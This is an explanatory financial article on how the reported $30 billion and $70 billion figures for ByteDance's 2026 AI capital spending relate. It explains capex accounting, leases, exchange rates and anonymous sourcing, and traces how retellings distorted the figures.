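# ByteDance's 2026 AI capital spending: how the reported $30 billion and $70 billion figures fit together

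## What is capital spending, and why must ByteDance's be learned from unnamed sources?

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company that Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded in Beijing in 2012. It is best known abroad for the short-video app TikTok, though Douyin, the Chinese counterpart, brings in more revenue. The company also runs Doubao, an AI assistant with 345 million monthly users according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), and sells AI models and computing power to businesses through a cloud service called Volcano Engine. In May 2026, one news organisation reported that ByteDance might invest about $30 billion that year, and another reported up to $70 billion, mainly for the chips, servers and buildings behind its AI products. Both figures came from unnamed sources.

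These are large sums even for a company of this size. 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元* puts ByteDance's revenue at about $200 billion for 2025 and about $120 billion for the first half of 2026, slightly more than Meta's over the same six months. These figures are also leaks. 董 took them from The Information, an American technology news site, which got them from people with knowledge of the results.

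### Why there are no accounts to look up

Readers can look up what Meta spends on data centres in its US annual report (Form 10-K), where the cash flow statement has a line for purchases of property and equipment. Meta has to publish this because its shares trade on a stock exchange. ByteDance's shares do not, and the company "does not publicly disclose its financial performance", as Jiang wrote in the South China Morning Post.

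The lack of public filings extends beyond ByteDance. Everlyn and colleagues, who track data centres building by building, write that in the Chinese market "the biggest tenant files no 10-K" and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

A stock market listing would end the secrecy, since a company going public has to issue a prospectus with audited accounts. It does not look close. The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026) describes a letter in which ByteDance proposed to postpone, by four years to December 2030, its deadline for either going public or letting outside shareholders sell back their whole stakes. (The evidence for this, too, is people who had reviewed the proposal. A spokesperson did not respond.)

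ByteDance's finance staff draw up its accounts, and investors and bankers presumably see parts of them. Figures leak because so many people have access to them.

### What counts as capital spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets it will use for several years. For an AI company, this mostly means AI infrastructure: chips, servers, networks, buildings and power equipment. Chips take the largest share. ByteDance's preliminary plan for 2026 set aside about 85 billion of its 160 billion yuan for AI processors, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report.

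Running costs cover what a company uses up as it operates, such as electricity, network traffic, advertising and wages. They generally include AI researchers' salaries, however long the research stays useful, and most rent. "AI spending" in a headline may therefore be much larger than AI capex. For instance, in the same letter to shareholders, ByteDance set out plans to offer its AI staff 300 million shares that track the value of the AI business. The plan could become a very expensive investment in AI, but none of it would be capex.

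Capex also measures money spent rather than machines bought. If the price of memory chips doubles, a company can spend more and end up with fewer servers.

### A $10 billion purchase in the accounts

Imagine a company much simpler than ByteDance. It takes in $50 billion a year from customers and pays out $30 billion a year in running costs. It has no debts and pays no tax. On 1 January it buys $10 billion of servers, pays on delivery, and expects them to last five years and then be worthless.

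The company pays the server maker the full amount in the first year. Because the company will use the servers for five years, accountants spread the cost over that period, charging $2 billion a year against profit so that each year bears its share. This yearly charge is called depreciation. It is a real cost, but it involves no further payment.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five years together |
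|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Running costs | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Depreciation | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| **Net profit** | 18 | 18 | 90 |
| **Operating cash flow** | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Capex | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Free cash flow** | 10 | 20 | 90 |

Net profit is what remains of revenue after all costs, including depreciation, interest and tax. In this example it is $18 billion every year. Operating cash flow is the cash the business produces before capital expenditure. Depreciation is not subtracted, so it is $20 billion a year. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. It is $10 billion in the first year and $20 billion in each of the others. Profit and free cash flow both total $90 billion over the five years, but a reader who saw only the first year's profit would think the company had $18 billion to spend when it had $10 billion.

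If the company buys another $10 billion of servers every January, its free cash flow is $10 billion each year. Profit falls gradually, because each new batch adds $2 billion to annual depreciation. It is $18 billion in the first year, then $16 billion, $14 billion, $12 billion, and $10 billion in the fifth, when it equals free cash flow. If the purchases grow from year to year, as they do at companies building up AI infrastructure, profit stays above free cash flow for as long as the growth lasts, because each purchase reduces cash immediately but reduces profit over several years.

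Depreciation is only one reason profit differs from cash flow. Customers who buy advertising in December may pay in February, so the sale counts towards profit before the money arrives. Preferred shares can also cause a difference. The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* relayed mainland press reports of a sharp fall in ByteDance's net profit under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules used in most countries outside the United States. Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin Group, replied in a post that the figure also reflected changes in preferred-stock and option-related costs, and that excluding these, profit had grown. Under IFRS, a company often has to treat preferred shares as debt if investors can demand their money back, and to revalue that debt as the company's worth changes. When the company's worth rises,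 so does the debt, and the increase counts as a loss even though the company has paid out no cash.

The buyback that ByteDance proposed in November 2026 could take up to $6 billion out of the company without appearing in either profit or capex.

When people told Bloomberg that ByteDance would cover much of its 2026 spending from its 2025 profit, they were using shorthand. A company pays for servers with cash, which may come from this year's business, savings or bank loans. The profit figure gives a rough idea of how much cash might be available, but it isn't a cash balance.

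### Renting the same servers

Suppose the imaginary company instead rents its servers for $2.5 billion a year. The five-year bill is $12.5 billion, more than the purchase price, because the owner wants a return. The company uses the same machines for the same work, but its capex is now zero, compared with $10 billion in the first year if it buys them. If the whole rent counts as a running cost, profit and free cash flow are both $17.5 billion every year.

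Accounting rules blur the line between capital spending and running costs a little. Under IFRS, a company that leases particular equipment or buildings for more than a year generally has to record them almost as if it had bought them with borrowed money. A contract for computing power that lets the supplier choose the machines remains a running cost. Some companies include long leases in the capex figures they announce, and some don't. Without published accounts, an outsider cannot tell whether a leaked figure includes them.

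This matters a great deal for ByteDance because it rents so much data-centre capacity. 凤凰网's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal about the same data-centre research, reports that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's capacity of more than 24 gigawatts and leases almost all of its share. That share is nearly 5 gigawatts. ByteDance also builds its own data centres, including a $614 million AI data centre near Datong in northern China, but on a much smaller scale.

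In many data centre leases, the landlord provides the hall, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. A company can therefore rent every building it uses and still have a huge capex bill for the servers. I can't be certain that ByteDance does this, but a plan that gave more than half its money to chips fits the pattern.

In other arrangements, the supplier owns the chips too. SiliconANGLE wrote that ByteDance was expected to lease more data-centre capacity overseas, where Nvidia's advanced processors are available, in case it could not import them. Such rent pays for AI computing power but would ordinarily not be counted in a capex figure.

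### From discussion to payment

Companies talk about more spending than they carry out, and the words in a news report usually show how far a sum has got.

At the earliest stage, executives are weighing options. Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) uses the verbs "considering" and "discussing", and "as much as" marks the top of a range. A plan is firmer because someone has chosen a figure to work towards, though it can still change. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) describes "planned" capital expenditure and compares it with a lower "preliminary plan" from late 2025. A budget is a plan that the people in charge have approved. It lets managers spend up to a set amount, and they may well spend less.

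ByteDance makes a commitment when it signs a contract that it cannot leave without paying, not when it agrees in principle. In early September 2026, 凤凰网's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) reported that ByteDance had obtained a very large bank loan, but that nobody had signed it yet because the banks were still settling how much each would lend.

Actual spending comes last, sometimes in a later year. If ByteDance orders servers in November 2026 and receives and pays for them in March 2027, the order is a 2026 commitment but the spending is 2027 capex. Some planned purchases never happen. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* reports that ByteDance was expected to buy 20,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips at about $20,000 each, or $400 million in all, if the authorities allowed the sale. The US government approved exports, but Feng reported that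 by May, the Chinese government had still not cleared Chinese companies to import the chips.

### What "people familiar with the matter" can establish

The phrase covers anyone with inside knowledge: an employee, an investor, a banker, a supplier. They ask for anonymity because they are passing on confidential information, or, as Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) puts it, "to discuss private financials". The reporter normally knows who they are and has some reason to think they are well informed. A careful report based on such sources is decent evidence that a figure was circulating inside or close to the company on a certain date.

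An unnamed source's account is much weaker evidence about what the figure meant. Readers cannot ask whether the source saw a document or heard the number in a meeting, whether the board had approved the figure, or whether it included leases. They also cannot check the source's motive, and a supplier hoping for orders has different reasons to talk than an investor worried about costs. A second source helps, but less if both sat through the same presentation.

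Repeating a report adds no evidence, but it can make a claim look firmer than it was. The Financial Times attributed the 160 billion yuan plan to people familiar with it. Reuters repeated this in *ByteDance plans to spend $23b towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, but warned that it "could not immediately verify the report". SiliconANGLE wrote that ByteDance "has revealed plans", and The Standard wrote that the company itself had "said" it would invest the 85 billion yuan for processors. A reader who saw all three articles might take them for a company announcement and two confirmations, when all three relied on the Financial Times report.

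A report is corroborated only when a second newsroom finds its own sources. This seems to have happened with the November buyback. The Information reported it first, and people who had reviewed the proposal then described it for the article in The Business Times.

Documents are more reliable than anonymous sources, and occasionally one comes from a company that, unlike ByteDance, has to publish. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traced a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore through the papers of Nscale, a British firm that rents out AI computing and was preparing to list in the United States. The subsidiary accounted for 73 per cent of Nscale's 2025 revenue. But the chips were in Nscale's data centre in Norway and ByteDance was the customer, so the papers document rented capacity, which a capex figure may not include.

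## What did the two reports say, and on what evidence?

On 22 December 2025, the Financial Times revealed ByteDance's preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026. The South China Morning Post (SCMP) compared its own figure with that plan in its May 2026 report.

### The December plan

Shah (2025), in *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, relayed the story for Reuters the same day and converted the sum to $22.74 billion, at about 7.04 yuan to the dollar. Zhang and Xing, in *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, gave a longer account for EqualOcean, a Chinese business news service. (They date the Financial Times story to 23 December, presumably because it was already Tuesday in Beijing.)

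Two people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times this information. They also said that ByteDance was investing 150 billion yuan in AI infrastructure in 2025, so the 2026 plan would raise spending by less than 7 per cent.

Of the total, 85 billion yuan, or 53 per cent, was for advanced AI processors, which is why some accounts give the share as "about half" and others, such as SiliconANGLE's, as "more than half".

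ByteDance expected to buy only a test batch of Nvidia's H200 chips, but the sources said that capex could rise significantly if the company were free to buy more. Around the turn of the year, Wency Chen of the SCMP reported that ByteDance intended to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, up from about 85 billion in 2025 (as summarised by de Sa-Mota, 2026, in *AI Daily*). The 2026 figure is 15 billion yuan more than the December plan allowed for AI processors of every make.

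The 85 billion figure is a little suspicious. The Financial Times's sources gave it as the 2026 budget for all AI processors, while Chen's sources gave it as the 2025 bill for Nvidia chips alone. The two accounts appeared within a fortnight of each other. They could both be true, but someone may have attached the figure to the wrong year.

It is also unclear whether the whole 160 billion was capex. The plan probably left out the billions of dollars that Zhang and Xing say ByteDance was spending on overseas data-centre leases. In March, Caixin Global (2026), the English-language service of a Chinese business magazine, instead described nearly 160 billion yuan as ByteDance's AI investment for 2026. It reported that over half would go to chips, 20 billion to upgrading large language models and applications, and 5 billion to recruiting AI specialists and funding research.

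Recruitment is a running cost, so either Caixin was describing a wider AI budget that happened to have the same total, or the Financial Times's sources used "capital expenditure" loosely. If chips took 85 billion yuan, Caixin's three items add up to 110 billion and leave about 50 billion for everything else, presumably buildings, networks and power. If none of the money for models and recruitment was capex, the plan's capex was closer to 135 billion than 160 billion. This uncertainty is small next to the gap between the two May figures, but it affects the baseline for one of them.

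### The SCMP report of 9 May

The SCMP published its story at 2 pm Hong Kong time on Saturday 9 May 2026. Some follow-ups are dated 10 May, but they retell the same story.

Feng and Ben Jiang cited two people familiar with the matter, who said ByteDance had raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to "more than 200 billion yuan", or about $30 billion. The two people said this was at least 25 per cent more than the preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan.

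"At least 25 per cent" and "more than 200 billion" give essentially the same information, since 200 billion yuan is exactly 25 per cent more than 160 billion. Both give only a minimum. Taken literally, the SCMP figure would be correct whether ByteDance planned to spend 201 billion yuan or 450 billion, though a source who had seen the higher number would be unlikely to describe it that way.

Only one of the two people explained the increase, attributing it to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips. Only the first reason means more computing power. Feng and Jiang don't say how much of the additional 40 billion yuan is due to each, so a reader cannot work out how much extra equipment the money would buy.

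Feng and Jiang also report that ByteDance had given a larger share of its budget to Chinese AI chips, which they describe as common practice among Chinese technology companies. The companies want to reduce their exposure to geopolitical risk, and Beijing wants them to use more domestic semiconductors. The reporters do not attribute the claim about ByteDance's budget to either source, and they give no percentage for the old share or the new one.

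In December, the Financial Times's sources said that unrestricted access to Nvidia's H200 could push capex up significantly. By 9 May ByteDance still did not have that access, but it had raised its plan anyway. The increase in the SCMP report is therefore separate from the one the Financial Times's sources described, which could in principle still be added to it.

It isn't clear exactly what the 200 billion covers. Feng and Jiang call it "planned capital expenditure" in a sentence about AI infrastructure and compare it with "AI capex" of 160 billion, which suggests that both numbers are for AI. But ByteDance also buys ordinary servers for its video apps, and presumably offices and other equipment, so a figure for all its capex would be larger than one for AI alone.

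This is fairly good evidence of its kind. Two people gave a figure, a direction of change and a comparison, and one of them gave reasons. They also knew about the 160 billion plan, but that doesn't show much because it had been in the newspapers since December. The reporters call the new figure planned, but do not say that ByteDance's board had approved it or that anyone had signed contracts.

### The Bloomberg report of 27 May

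Eighteen days later, Bloomberg Law reported that ByteDance "is discussing expenditures of as much as $70 billion this year" as it builds data centres and other AI infrastructure. That would be more than double its capital spending in 2025. ByteDance aimed to lead the Chinese AI market and challenge the top American companies abroad.

Bloomberg's sources were again people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity. Bloomberg did not say how many there were when it introduced the figure, but the plural means at least two, so neither report clearly has more sources.

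Bloomberg's wording is cautious, with one exception. The text states that ByteDance "will underwrite much of that spending" from the roughly $50 billion of profit it earned in 2025. It is odd to be sure how a company will pay for something it has not decided to buy, and the likeliest explanation is that the reporter compressed a conditional statement. The sentence should not count as evidence that ByteDance had made up its mind. (The profit figure is itself a leak.)

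Other outlets' accounts of the Bloomberg story supply four more details, with varying support:

- **A range in yuan.** Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026*, a newsletter of 28 May, attributes to Bloomberg a range of 400 to 500 billion yuan. DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, carried the same range on 27 May.
- **Spending in 2025.** Asia Tech Review puts it at around $25 billion, and so does Rallies' *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, a short item on an investing site.
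- **A possible $100 billion in 2027.** Both of them mention this too. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, includes the condition that economic and business conditions stay good.
- **Quarterly review.** Rallies describes the figures as preliminary and subject to review every quarter. This has the thinnest support of the four, although it fits the cautious verbs in Bloomberg's own text.

The bottom of Bloomberg's range is 400 billion yuan, twice the SCMP's 200 billion, so the two headline figures can't be opposite ends of the same range.

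The table gives all the figures in yuan and dollars, converted at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the rate used in the most common conversion of the SCMP figure in May.

| Figure | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure in 2025, as reported in December | 150 | 22 |
| Capex in 2025, from accounts of the Bloomberg story | 170 | 25 |
| The December plan for 2026 | 160 | 24 |
| The SCMP figure for 2026 | more than 200 | more than 29 |
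| Bloomberg's range for 2026, lower end | 400 | 59 |
| The Bloomberg figure for 2026 | up to 476 | up to 70 |
| Bloomberg's range for 2026, upper end | 500 | 74 |

The upper end of the range is slightly above the headline's $70 billion. ByteDance's managers probably discussed the spending in yuan, since 400 and 500 billion are round numbers, unlike 476 billion. If so, the $70 billion is a rounded conversion, and a difference of a few billion dollars is not significant.

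The reports also start from different figures for 2025. Accounts of Bloomberg's story give $25 billion, or about 170 billion yuan, which is about 13 per cent more than the 150 billion yuan given by the Financial Times's sources. The two groups of sources may have counted different things, or one may have had a later number. Bloomberg's range is 2.4 to 2.9 times the $25 billion figure, which is consistent with "more than double".

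Both figures are surprisingly large next to the spending of ByteDance's largest Chinese rivals. Simonetta, in *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI*, puts Tencent's capital expenditure at 79.2 billion yuan in 2025 and Alibaba's at 126 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2026, or about 205 billion together. ByteDance would spend about as much as the two combined under the SCMP figure, and more than twice as much under the Bloomberg figure. Both figures are still far below those for the American companies. Simonetta gives a total of up to $725 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2026, or up to about $181 billion each on average.

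On 24 June, Bloomberg's article on a bank loan, *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026), repeated both the $70 billion figure for 2026 and the possible $100 billion for 2027, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Власник TikTok планує залучити рекордний кредит на 20 мільярдів доларів під ШІ* (2026). In early September, when the banks had agreed to lend, 凤凰网 still described ByteDance as "considering" $70 billion, and 丁 still described it as "discussing" up to that amount.

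It would be unusual for a company to still be discussing its budget for the year in September, when two-thirds of the year had gone. More likely, the journalists were reusing the background paragraph from May. These later stories are therefore poor evidence that the talks were still going on. They also don't add to the evidence for the $70 billion figure or show that ByteDance had adopted it.

### What changed in the retelling

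Most people who saw the two figures probably saw them second-hand. Some retellings changed the numbers enough to create a false conflict or a false agreement between the reports.

Other outlets repeated the SCMP story fairly accurately. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* kept both "over" and "at least". Zhang (2026), in *ByteDance (字节跳动) Raises 2026 AI Infrastructure Budget to 200 Billion RMB*, kept "at least 25%" but dropped "more than" before the 200 billion, and so described a rise from 160 billion to 200 billion, which is exactly 25 per cent, as "at least" 25 per cent. Ground News' *ByteDance boosts AI infrastructure spending by 25% to $28 billion this year*, which reproduces a summary by the Chinese technology site TechNode, dropped both qualifiers and so presented an open-ended figure as a precise one. The summary also calls the 160 billion a budget that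 ByteDance had "initially set", whereas Feng and Jiang had described a preliminary plan.

The articles also convert the same 200 billion yuan into different dollar amounts: $30 billion in the SCMP, $29.4 billion in Zhang's article and $28 billion in TechNode's summary. The $30 billion figure is $29.4 billion rounded. The $28 billion figure implies more than 7.1 yuan to the dollar, a weaker yuan than Shah used in December, so TechNode was probably using an old exchange rate.

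Exchange rates also affect comparisons over time. The SCMP figure is 25 per cent higher than the December plan in yuan. In dollars, the increase from Shah's $22.74 billion to Zhang's $29.4 billion is 29 per cent, because the yuan had risen against the dollar in the meantime.

Other outlets repeated Bloomberg's story less accurately, making the spending sound more certain than Bloomberg had. DoNews wrote in its headline that ByteDance "plans" to spend up to $70 billion, and InternetUA also used "plans". Simonetta's headline said the company was "ready to invest". Asia Tech Review went furthest, saying ByteDance had "committed" to "more than $70 billion". Both parts of that claim are wrong, because Bloomberg reported a discussion rather than a commitment, and its headline gave $70 billion as the maximum. The "more than" may come from the upper end of the yuan range, which the newsletter converted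 to $74 billion.

All of these changes make the spending sound more certain than Bloomberg did. "Plans" is shorter than "is discussing spending as much as" and makes a stronger headline. A reader who saw only the retellings would think the $70 billion was as firm as the 200 billion yuan the SCMP reported as planned, but Bloomberg described it as under discussion.

Simonetta, writing for the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, spread the $70 billion over 2026 and 2027, where Bloomberg wrote "this year". The figure may have been mixed up with the possible $100 billion for the following year, or the mistake may come from the English version, which is a machine translation. This may be the most misleading of the errors, because $70 billion over two years is $35 billion a year, which is consistent with "more than 200 billion yuan". Someone who read the SCMP and then Il Sole 24 Ore would conclude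 that the two reports agreed.

Feedbagel's *ByteDance Considers Up to $70 Billion in AI Infrastructure Spending for 2025* dates the spending a year too early. The site correctly quotes Bloomberg's opening lines, including "this year", but its own headline and summary give 2025. A reader could catch the error without any other source, since Bloomberg published in May 2026 and compared the sum with ByteDance's spending the year before.

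The largest figure in circulation, US$89 billion, almost certainly came from a currency mix-up. On 29 May a web page reported that ByteDance was considering spending up to that amount, and credited The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper. In September, 凤凰网 reported ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan as about 37.6 billion Singapore dollars, a rate of 1.27 Singapore dollars to the US dollar. At that rate, US$70 billion is about 89 billion Singapore dollars. Someone evidently put "US" in front of the Singapore dollar amount, which overstated the figure by US$19 billion.

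The Standard misreported the December plan when it wrote that the 85 billion yuan was for "the AI CPU". The budget was for specialised chips such as Nvidia's H200, which do most of the computing in AI systems. A CPU is the general-purpose processor found in any computer.

### Did ByteDance comment?

ByteDance does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied either of the May figures. Zhang and Xing note that it also did not respond to the Financial Times's request for comment in December.

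Such silence is weak evidence either way, because a private company has no duty to correct the press and may be happy for competitors and suppliers to misjudge its plans. Still, ByteDance does sometimes object. In December 2024 The Information reported that the company planned to spend up to $7 billion on Nvidia chips in 2025, and expected to invest over $20 billion in chips, data centres and other hardware such as submarine cables. According to TechNode (2024), a ByteDance spokesperson called the claims about Nvidia chips inaccurate.

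The following month, ByteDance issued a denial that bears more directly on capex. The Edge Malaysia's *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$20b capex in 2025, mostly on AI* (2025) carries a Reuters story in which two people said ByteDance had earmarked more than 150 billion yuan for capital expenditure in 2025, about half of it for infrastructure abroad. ByteDance replied, "The anonymously sourced information about our spending is incorrect," but did not elaborate.

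Eleven months later, two sources told the Financial Times that ByteDance was investing 150 billion yuan in AI infrastructure in 2025. Reuters may have been right all along and ByteDance's denial unfounded. But ByteDance could have been objecting to a detail, such as the share going abroad, or the Financial Times's sources could have been repeating the old plan rather than reporting actual spending. Reuters's figure was also for all capex, with much of it for AI, while the Financial Times's December figure was for AI infrastructure. ByteDance never explained what was incorrect, so we can't use its denial to choose between these explanations.

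Earlier reports of ByteDance's spending plans for 2025 also conflicted. Two days before the Reuters story, which put total capex at about $20.6 billion, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend $12 billion on AI infrastructure.

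## How do the two figures fit together?

At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the SCMP figure of 200 billion yuan is $29.4 billion. The Bloomberg figure of $70 billion is 476 billion yuan, about 2.4 times as much. Even the bottom of Bloomberg's reported range, 400 billion yuan, is twice the SCMP figure.

The SCMP published its report eighteen days before Bloomberg Law's, so it could not have addressed the gap between the two figures. Bloomberg Law opened its story by comparing the $70 billion with ByteDance's 2025 spending, not with the plan the SCMP had reported. Any explanation of the gap is therefore an inference from the reports' wording, their dates and older leaks.

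### What exchange rates can explain

The yuan rose against the dollar while these figures were leaking. In January 2025, SiliconANGLE's *ByteDance sets aside about $20B for AI spending this year* (2025) relayed a Reuters story that converted 150 billion yuan to $20.64 billion, or 7.27 yuan to the dollar. By September 2026, Caixin's *字节跳动获得296亿美元贷款* (2026) was equating $29.6 billion with 198.7 billion yuan, or 6.71 to the dollar. Between those two rates, 200 billion yuan is worth between $27.5 billion and $29.8 billion. Exchange rates can therefore explain why the outlets that retold the SCMP story gave figures from $28 billion to $30 billion, but they can't explain the $70 billion figure, because 200 billion yuan would equal $70 billion only at 2.86 yuan to the dollar.

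Some articles mix old and new exchange rates. GMT Eight's *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* (2026) converts 200 billion yuan to about $30 billion, but converts 100 billion yuan, a figure from an older Reuters story, to $14.29 billion. At the second rate, 200 billion yuan would be about $28.6 billion.

An old exchange rate might also explain why the top of Bloomberg's reported range, 500 billion yuan, comes to more than the $70 billion in the headline. At 7.14 yuan to the dollar, it would be $70 billion. Many companies set a rate when they draw up a budget and use it all year. If ByteDance did so, "up to $70 billion" and "up to 500 billion yuan" could be the same amount. This is a guess, and using the old rate would only raise the ratio between the two May figures from 2.4 to 2.5.

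(The $29.6 billion in Caixin's article is ByteDance's bank loan. It happens to be worth almost exactly as much as the SCMP figure, so "200 billion yuan" in a headline from September onwards may refer to borrowing and have nothing to do with the capex plan.)

### A floor and a ceiling

The SCMP's sources gave a minimum and Bloomberg's gave a maximum. Spending of 300 billion yuan in 2026, for example, would fit both "more than 200 billion yuan" and "as much as $70 billion". The SCMP's sources were also describing a plan, while Bloomberg's were describing a discussion, and ByteDance could have planned to spend one amount while discussing a higher one.

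The reports do not contradict each other, but this tells us little, because a minimum is always compatible with a higher maximum. People normally pick a bound close to the number they have in mind, so the SCMP figure most naturally suggests a plan to spend perhaps 200 to 220 billion yuan.

Bloomberg's sources also seem to have given a minimum, the 400 billion yuan that Asia Tech Review and DoNews reported. The natural reading of the reports is therefore that one group of sources put ByteDance's spending slightly above 200 billion yuan and another put it at 400 billion or more.

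The 400 billion floor is less well supported than the $70 billion ceiling because it comes from secondhand accounts. Without that floor, the range discussed could have started at the existing plan, leaving much less of a discrepancy to explain.

### Do the figures cover the same things?

The Bloomberg figure might be larger because it covers more. Bloomberg Law wrote of ByteDance's "capital spending", which could mean all its capex, whereas the SCMP figure may cover only AI infrastructure.

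The figures for 2025 allow a rough test of this. The Financial Times's sources said that ByteDance was spending 150 billion yuan on AI infrastructure that year, or about $21 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Accounts of the Bloomberg story put ByteDance's capex for the same year at about $25 billion, nearly 1.2 times as much. (Aesop Academy (2026), a weak source, is a third outlet that credits Bloomberg with this number.) If the difference in scope was no greater in 2026, adjusting for it would raise the SCMP figure from $29 billion to about $35 billion, which is still only half of the reported $70 billion.

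Bloomberg's sources counted about $4 billion of spending in 2025 that the Financial Times's sources did not. That extra spending would have to be about $41 billion in 2026 to explain the gap between that year's figures.

Capex figures for the same company often differ by 10 or 20 per cent, even when it publishes accounts. Caixin Global (2026) puts the capex of Tencent, one of ByteDance's main Chinese rivals, at 52.8 billion yuan for the quarter that ended in June 2026. NextFin News, in an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, puts Tencent's capex payments for the same quarter at about 59.3 billion yuan, 12 per cent more. Presumably one figure is the capex recorded in the accounts and the other is the cash paid during the quarter.

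The test is only as reliable as its 2025 figures, which were also leaked. Two other comparisons give a larger difference in scope. Bloomberg Law wrote that $70 billion would be more than double the 2025 total, so that total must have been below $35 billion, though not necessarily as low as $25 billion. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported $12 billion for planned AI infrastructure, while Reuters reported $20.6 billion for all planned capex. The table applies all three ratios to the SCMP figure.

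| Comparison for 2025 | Ratio | SCMP figure after adjustment | Factor left to reach $59 billion | Factor left to reach $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of $25 billion against AI infrastructure of $21 billion | 1.2 | $35 billion | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Capex of just under $35 billion against AI infrastructure of $21 billion | 1.6 | $48 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Planned capex of $20.6 billion against planned AI infrastructure of $12 billion | 1.7 | $51 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 |

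None of the three reaches $59 billion, the bottom of Bloomberg's range. The last ratio is probably too generous, because by December the Financial Times's sources put 2025 AI infrastructure spending at 150 billion yuan, far above $12 billion.

The more serious weakness is that the test assumes ByteDance's spending had the same make-up in both years, when the overseas share may have grown. After reporting the SCMP figure, The Decoder mentioned two projects abroad, one of $25 billion in Thailand and one of $1.2 billion in Finland. Even if the SCMP's sources had left both out and ByteDance paid for both in full during 2026, which would be extraordinary for a project the size of the Thai one, the total would be about $56 billion, still a little short of Bloomberg's range.

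Reuters's sources said about half of the 2025 capex plan was for spending outside China. If the split was the same in 2026, and the SCMP's sources counted only the Chinese half, the worldwide total would be 400 billion yuan, exactly the lower end of Bloomberg's range.

This explanation doesn't fit the 2025 figures. The SCMP's sources compared their figure of 200 billion yuan with the December plan of 160 billion, and the Financial Times's sources compared that plan with 150 billion in 2025. If the 200 billion covers only China, the 150 billion must too, unless somebody compared unlike things. ByteDance would then have spent about 300 billion yuan ($43 billion) worldwide in 2025, and $70 billion would not be more than double that.

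Leases are harder to rule out. ByteDance leases data centres as well as building its own, and IFRS generally treats a long lease almost like a purchase. If ByteDance took on a ten-year lease at $1 billion a year, a capex figure that included leases would rise by several billion dollars at once, though ByteDance would pay only $1 billion in rent in the first year. Bloomberg's sources may have included leases while the SCMP's did not. The 2025 test would not detect this if ByteDance started far more leases in 2026 than in 2025. No source reports that the $70 billion includes leases. A prospectus or a breakdown of the $70 billion by country and type of asset would settle the matter.

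### Orders that run past December

Chip buyers often sign contracts for several years of deliveries. If Bloomberg's sources were counting everything ByteDance might order in 2026, and the SCMP's only what it would pay for in that year, Bloomberg's total would be much larger.

Some circumstantial evidence supports this. In the same month as the two reports, Bloomberg reported that the American chip designer Qualcomm had agreed to supply ByteDance with millions of AI chips. GMT Eight repeated this without giving a price or delivery dates, but an order that large could easily run past December. Chinese companies also announce investment over several years. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* mentions Alibaba's programme of 380 billion yuan over three years, and a careless reader could mistake such a total for one year's budget.

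The reporting on the $70 billion, however, suggests that it covers 2026 alone. Bloomberg Law described it as spending "this year" and compared it with the year before. Bloomberg's sources also gave a separate figure for 2027, the possible $100 billion. If the $70 billion included chips for 2027, the two totals would overlap, and sources with a separate figure for each year would probably have noticed.

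Advance payments could have a similar effect without anyone miscounting. According to NextFin News, about 51.4 billion of Tencent's 59.3 billion yuan of capex payments in the June quarter were prepayments for computing power. These counted toward that quarter's total, though the computing power might come much later. If ByteDance's suppliers asked for similar terms, a forecast of its 2026 payments could be far higher than a plan that counted the equipment due to arrive that year.

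This seems possible, since chips were scarce and sellers could ask for money up front. But nobody has reported such terms for ByteDance. The contracts would show them, and a big enough prepayment might eventually appear in the accounts of a listed supplier such as Qualcomm.

### Sources in different parts of the company

The two groups of sources seem to have known about different subjects. One of the SCMP's sources talked about memory chip prices, and Feng and Jiang had also learned how ByteDance was dividing its budget between Chinese and foreign chips, which are things that people who buy hardware would know. Bloomberg's sources talked about the profit that would pay for the spending and about the following year, and Rallies adds that ByteDance would review the figures every quarter. Those subjects are closer to the work of a finance department, or to what a company tells its investors.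 Neither newsroom described its sources' jobs, so this is an inference from what they talked about.

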